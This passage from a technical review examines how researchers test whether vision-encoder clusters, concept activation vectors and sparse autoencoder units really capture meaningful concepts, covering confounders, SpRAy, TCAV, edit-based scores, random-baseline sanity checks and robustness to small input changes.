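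A cluster that people can describe may not be semantic. For some of the least pure clusters, a description such as "low quality photo" helped people more than the ten examples did. It accurately described what the images had in common, which was unrelated to what they showed.

A successful prediction also doesn't show that the description identifies the cause. If people know only that a cluster contains "dogs", they will pick the right image 90% of the time for both A and B. We could separate the encoders by showing people a high-quality dog and a low-quality cat. People who choose the dog will be wrong every time for A and almost always right for B.

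Laina and colleagues also tested descriptions written by a program, which captioned each image and then chose for each cluster the caption closest to the others in that cluster and farthest from those in other clusters. In the least pure MoCo clusters, people did slightly better with these captions (83.7%) than with human descriptions (78.3%), though in most other groups they did slightly worse.

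### Confounders that nobody suspected

Splitting, regression, matching and most editing test only the properties someone thought of. If nearly all the dogs in our collection had been photographed outdoors and nearly all the cats indoors, an encoder that grouped the pictures by daylight could pass every test for JPEG quality and look just like encoder B.

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced for classifiers, is a method for finding such confounders by clustering explanations instead of images.

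1. For each image of a category, use layer-wise relevance propagation to make a heatmap of the pixels that contributed to the label.
2. Shrink the heatmaps, and link each one to those most similar to it.
3. Divide the resulting network of links into groups.
4. Look at the images and heatmaps in each group to see what the classifier used.

Step 3 uses spectral clustering, which computes the eigenvalues of L = I − D⁻¹S, where S is the table of link strengths and D is a diagonal table of each heatmap's total link strength. When the heatmaps form m groups with no links between them, exactly m eigenvalues are zero. In practice, the number of eigenvalues near zero before a clear jump suggests how many different strategies the classifier has.

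Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older kind of classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. They found that it used four strategies for recognising horses. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding scenery, and two on a source tag in the corner, one for portrait pictures and the other for landscape. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers confirmed the tag's effect by editing images. Removing it made the classifier's evidence for "horse" much weaker, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse".

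People had already found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so a second case is better evidence that SpRAy can find something unsuspected. Software padded the borders of pictures to make them square for a neural network trained on the same collection. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

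*Finding and removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2022) extended SpRAy to ImageNet, faces and skin lesions. An earlier version (2019) scores each category by how clearly its explanations separate into groups, so that people know where to look first. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) used SpRAy on brain scans and traced a shortcut to skull-stripping, in which software removes everything but the brain from the scan.

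Delzer and Bender's tests were less encouraging. They used SpRAy to find which images contained a known confounder, in collections where the rarest combinations made up only 1% of the images. It worked well when the confounder was background brightness. But in the watermarked portraits, only 20% of the 30 unsmiling faces that SpRAy marked as having the bold watermark did have it. When the confounder was the person's gender and the label was hair colour, they got no usable groups. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the groups by hand on t-SNE and UMAP plots, which can show false clusters.

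SpRAy also found properties that Delzer and Bender were not looking for. In one set of tissue images, it grouped pictures by a black bar that covered part of some of them, and it often grouped the portraits with different hair colours by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat this as a distraction from the intended confounder. It is arguably a success for a method meant to find unsuspected confounders, though it shows that one obvious artefact can hide a subtler one.

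SpRAy explains a classifier's labels, so using it on clusters first requires a classifier that predicts the cluster. BiLRP doesn't need one, and it highlighted the printed text in chest X-rays without any record of which collection each scan came from. But pixel heatmaps locate a property without identifying it, and a property spread over the whole image, such as JPEG quality, may not stand out.

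Another approach uses a program to make small, realistic changes to an image until the classifier's label flips. A person then judges whether the picture now shows something else. If it doesn't, the program has probably changed a confounder. Delzer and Bender tested a correction method that adds such edited images to the training set with their original labels. An unbiased network replaced the person in their tests. Accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% on the balanced squares and from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiling faces, but didn't improve in one version of the tissue task. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier work in which the method helped even when the confounder and the label coincided completely.

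Testing on images from a very different source can break the link between a concept and many of its confounders at once, without anyone having to identify them first. Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on ObjectNet, which shows objects in cluttered scenes and at unusual angles, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same (a rank correlation of 0.81). But some confounders, such as the pasture behind cows, are common to most sources.

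## Do concept directions found inside vision networks pass such checks?

Concept directions pass some of these checks, but their names are often wrong or too broad. A concept direction is a direction in the embedding that researchers take to represent one property. Researchers turned to directions because a picture has many properties, while k-means and similar methods put it in only one cluster. A photograph of an orange bird on a branch might be grouped with birds, orange things or branches, but it can score highly on the directions for "bird", "orange" and "branch" at once.

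### Directions learned from example images

Finding a concept activation vector (CAV) takes four steps, starting from a concept that a person has chosen. *Adversarial TCAV* (2020) gives the example of using fins to find pictures of sharks.

1. Collect some pictures that show the concept and some "random" pictures that don't.
2. Compute the embeddings of both groups at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the groups.
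4. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept pictures.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced CAVs together with a test, TCAV, of whether the network's output responds to the concept. If h(x) is the network's score for a category, given the embedding x, its sensitivity to the concept vector v is

S(x) = ∇h(x) · v.

S is the rate at which the category's score rises as an image's embedding moves slightly along the concept direction v. The TCAV score is the share of the category's images for which S is positive.

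The simplest way to get a CAV is to subtract the mean embedding of the random pictures from that of the concept pictures. Suppose an encoder computes one number for fins and one for water. Every fin picture also shows water, so the mean embedding of the fin pictures is (1, 1). A fifth of the random pictures show water and none show fins, so their mean is (0, 0.2), and the CAV is (1, 0.8). If the network's "canoe" score depends only on water, S is positive for every canoe picture and the TCAV score is 1, as if the network used fins to recognise canoes. If all the random pictures had shown water, the CAV would have been (1, 0) and the TCAV score 0.

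The random pictures therefore matter as much as the concept pictures. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) show in *Concept Activation Vectors* that two published variants, PatternCAV and FastCAV, give this difference of means, up to a scale factor. Ridge regression, another common choice, approaches the same direction when its penalty is large.

In one of their tests, on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the concept was "blue" and the random images were pure noise. A classifier could separate these by smoothness alone, so high accuracy would be poor evidence that the network represents blue. Schnoor and colleagues also showed that manipulating the concept vector can push the sensitivities of three categories in directions chosen beforehand. This is a worst case and doesn't show how much an honest choice of random images would change the result. The usual precaution is to repeat the test with several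 random sets, which protects against an unlucky draw but not against a confounding feature in the concept images, such as water in every picture of a fin.

### Units learned without examples

A sparse autoencoder needs no examples of a concept. It is a small network that researchers train on the embeddings from a finished encoder. It rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

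x ≈ x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Each direction d, together with its activation z, is a unit. The autoencoder computes the activations from x with one linear layer and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|),

where the first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second favours few and small activations. A popular variant, TopK, keeps only the K largest activations.

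People usually name a unit after the images that activate it most. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 units on CLIP. One unit responded to Rio de Janeiro, Brazil's flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not to Machu Picchu or Argentina's flag. A unit found in DINOv2 also responded to Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps, so anyone who had tested it only on Brazilian pictures would have given it the wrong name.

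The training objective can also build a confounder into a unit. Suppose fins and water always appear together, and the encoder represents them by two perpendicular directions of length 1. Two units with activations of 1 add 2λ to the penalty. A single unit pointing halfway between them, with an activation of √2, reconstructs the embedding equally well and adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours using one unit for both features. Its top images will all show fins, so people may well call it "fins" even though it also represents water.

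### Comparing units with human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used images to test for this problem. They trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 units, on CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings. The images came from CUB, a set of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, and COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object.

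The first score that Klotz and colleagues use measures correlation. For each attribute, a program picks up to three units and predicts that the attribute is present if any of them is active, and the score is the F1 of these predictions. Longer lists of units produce more matches by chance, so they subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Their second score measures the response to edits. An image generator changed one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, or removed one kind of object from a scene. After the edits were checked, 2,933 pairs of original and edited bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes remained. Each pair counts as 1 if the attribute's units switch on, −1 if they switch off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. If the units for an added attribute switch on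 in 50 of 100 pairs and off in 10, the average is 0.40. If those for a removed attribute switch off in 30 of 100 and on in 5, the average is −0.25, and the score is 0.40 − (−0.25) = 0.65.

Trained autoencoders scored clearly higher than untrained ones and random activations on both tests, and both baselines had edit scores near zero. Some established measures failed this comparison. The monosemanticity score, which measures how alike the images that activate a unit are, hardly changed. A measure of how well an autoencoder preserves each image's neighbours was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

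Vision autoencoders do learn something about visible attributes, but their units matched these attributes much less well than a linear classifier trained on the embeddings for each one. For TopK autoencoders on CLIP embeddings of birds, the correlation score rose up to 2,048 units, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. The larger autoencoders had found units that correlated with an attribute but did not respond to it. The edit score fell less sharply with DINOv2. On the scenes, the correlation score did not predict which autoencoders would respond correctly to edits.

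One unit was matched to "sports ball", but all four of its top images were tennis scenes, and one contained no visible ball. In a similar error, the label was birds with orange upperparts, but three of the four top images showed birds with orange underparts instead, so "orange bird" would have been a better name.

The edits were imperfect. The researchers rechecked a sample of bird pairs without knowing the automatic filter's decisions, and rejected 10.7% of the pairs it had passed. Units matched to unedited attributes also switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. Klotz and colleagues call this drift low, but the rate for birds seems substantial. Either the image generator changed more than it should have, or the units respond to more than the attributes they were matched to.

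### Predicting activations from a description

A unit's name should also help someone predict which images activate it. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated this test for images. They trained 27 autoencoders, one for each combination of three encoders (DINOv2, a vision transformer and SigLIP), three image collections and three types of autoencoder.

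1. Divide each image into 16 squares and have a program describe each square in words.
2. Take the ten images that activate a unit most, and show a language model the descriptions and activations for five of them.
3. Ask the model what the unit responds to.
4. Ask it to use this explanation to predict the activations for the other five images and five random ones, again from descriptions.
5. Compute the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

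The table gives the range of results for each type of autoencoder. Matching pursuit picks units one at a time, each to explain the part of the embedding that the earlier units have not explained.

| Type | Units active (%) | Variance reproduced | Correlation with predictions | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50 | 0.93–0.99 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.003–0.106 |
| TopK | 20 | 0.90–0.99 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.002–0.058 |
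| Matching pursuit | 0.8 | 0.89–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.0004–0.015 |

All of the autoencoders reproduced the embeddings well, but the explanations predicted activations only weakly to moderately. The explanations did carry some information, since shuffling them in one configuration lowered the correlation from 0.35 to −0.01. Matching pursuit scored best on one measure of interpretability, the prediction of activations, and worst on the other, monosemanticity. Only three pairs of the study's seven measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations were in the opposite direction from what the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts.

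These results may be unusually pessimistic, because an autoencoder with half its units active is hardly sparse. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that the descriptions lose visual detail, so a low score may reflect the descriptions rather than the unit. They compared the program's scores with people's on 14 images and two units. The correlation was 0.62, but with so few images the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

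A high score would not rule out a confounder either. "Tennis" and "sports ball" would make similar predictions for most photographs.

### Would a partly random autoencoder do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values. Most of the work was on text, using the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In one baseline, the directions d stayed at their random starting values. In another, the weights that determine which inputs activate a unit stayed random. In a third, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

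The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. The second column gives the accuracy of predicting a concept, such as positive sentiment, from a single unit, where guessing would give 0.5. The third column gives scores for edits that should change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others.

| Autoencoder | Variance reproduced | Concept from one unit | Edits |
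|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In an automated test of descriptions, the autoencoder with directions kept near random scored 0.88, while the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained autoencoders, and that such scores can't show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

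The second conclusion is well supported, but "match" is too strong. Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of single units and 20 of 30 comparisons of edits. The edit score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, an autoencoder that reproduced none of the variance scored 0.49 and fully trained ones scored only 0.53, so the similar edit scores on that model are weak evidence.

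The strongest baseline isn't very random. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction r and still move to 0.8r + 0.6f, where f is a real feature perpendicular to r. Its cosine with f is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in a space this large typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could also change the weights that determine the activations.

The clearest evidence comes from artificial data, where the true directions are known. Korznikov and colleagues combined 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four reproduced about 71% of the variance, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right directions.

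For images, Korznikov and colleagues only compared example pictures from trained and random autoencoders on CLIP. Some trained units in layers 3 and 9 looked clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Klotz and colleagues' comparison is better evidence for vision, although their untrained autoencoder had no trained parts and was probably easier to beat than Korznikov and colleagues' random ones.

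### Switching a unit off

None of these image tests shows whether the network uses a unit. Stevens and colleagues tested this by changing a unit's activation from z to z′ and passing the altered embedding to the rest of the network. They kept the part of the embedding that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, so the only change is

x′ = x + (z′ − z)d.

Researchers selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a CLIP unit that responded most strongly to images of blue feathers. When they suppressed it, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. In another test, a classifier used DINOv2 embeddings to label each part of a scene. Suppressing a "sand" unit throughout the scene changed the labels of sandy areas to "earth, ground" and "water" and left the other labels largely unaffected.

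Such a test supports the claim that the network uses this unit, because the output changed when only this unit was changed. But these are selected examples, with no success rate given. It would help to know how often suppressing an unrelated unit by the same amount also changes the species.

The test also doesn't show that the unit's name is right. For example, suppressing the merged unit for fins and water removes both properties from the embedding, so the "shark" score would fall even if the network recognised sharks by water alone. Similarly, the blue-jay result would be the same if the unit responded to any blue patch. To check the name, we need pictures that contain one property without the other, such as a blue cup or a fin on dry land.

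Stevens and colleagues argue that CAVs reveal only correlations, while autoencoders allow causal tests. This understates what TCAV does with CAVs, since it measures how the output responds to a small movement along the vector. Both methods face the same problem of naming their vectors correctly.

### Small changes to the input

An autoencoder receives only the embedding. If someone alters a photograph of a car so that its embedding matches a dog's, as Sabour and colleagues did, the autoencoder will activate the same units as it does for the dog. Invisible changes can therefore alter which concepts an image seems to contain.

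Two small experiments with images had more reassuring results. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* describes perturbations that made a network label a noise image and an unrelated photograph as zebras, with 100% and 99% confidence. The altered images' TCAV scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras, so the scores could help detect such attacks. But the attack targeted only the label, and an attacker who also targeted the concept scores might avoid detection. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022), which uses regions of the embedding instead of single directions, found its concept scores robust to perturbations and to new backgrounds. The perturbation test used concepts such as loops in handwritten digits, which are much simpler than photographs.

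The most detailed measurements come from language models. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) replaced or added a single token (a word or part of one) in short texts. After the most disruptive replacement, only about 20–30% of the autoencoder's originally most active units were still among the most active. Simple classifiers trained on the language model's activations missed the text's general topic or tone at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. The set of most active autoencoder units was therefore much more fragile than the information about topic or tone in the model's activations.

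Even swapping in an ordinary synonym changed about 30% of the most active units. But it never switched on or off the units that Li and colleagues had selected, so strongly active units seem fairly safe from accidental changes.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for TopK autoencoders, also using language models. If the autoencoder keeps the 32 units with the highest values, and the 32nd and 33rd have values of 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny shift can swap them. Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts and measured what share of active units stayed active. Raising the number of units kept from 32 to 128 lowered this share from 64.5% to 49.7% for rarely active units, while the total number of units made little difference. Units closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6%. Extra training to keep active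 units above their closest competitors raised the share for rarely active units by 8.8 percentage points.

TopK autoencoders for images have the same cutoff, so something similar probably happens when a photograph is cropped or compressed, though these language-model results don't show how often.

### What the methods still offer

Korznikov and colleagues and Li and colleagues both say that their results are not grounds for rejecting sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues criticise how researchers evaluate them, and Li and colleagues suggest using attacks to filter out unreliable units. Klotz and colleagues' edit tests provide a stronger argument for sparse autoencoders, because trained units responded to real changes in visible attributes and untrained ones didn't.

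Researchers can also use autoencoders to find possible differences between encoders that they hadn't thought to look for. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP unit that responded to car crashes, plane crashes and cartoons of crashes. The closest DINOv2 unit they found did not respond reliably to all of these. The researchers suggest that training on captions leads CLIP to group pictures that look different but have similar meanings. A few hand-picked units aren't enough to establish this, but the hypothesis is specific enough to test.

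The main advantage for someone looking for confounders is that a background can have its own unit. The two units in Chiaburu and colleagues' study with people responded to branches and water. If images of birds on branches cluster together, a researcher can't tell from the cluster alone whether the birds or the branches caused it. With separate units for birds and branches, the researcher can suppress one and see whether the images still cluster. This works only if birds and branches vary separately in the training images. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some of the units that matched none of their annotations respond to backgrounds or low-level features, but they haven't tested this.
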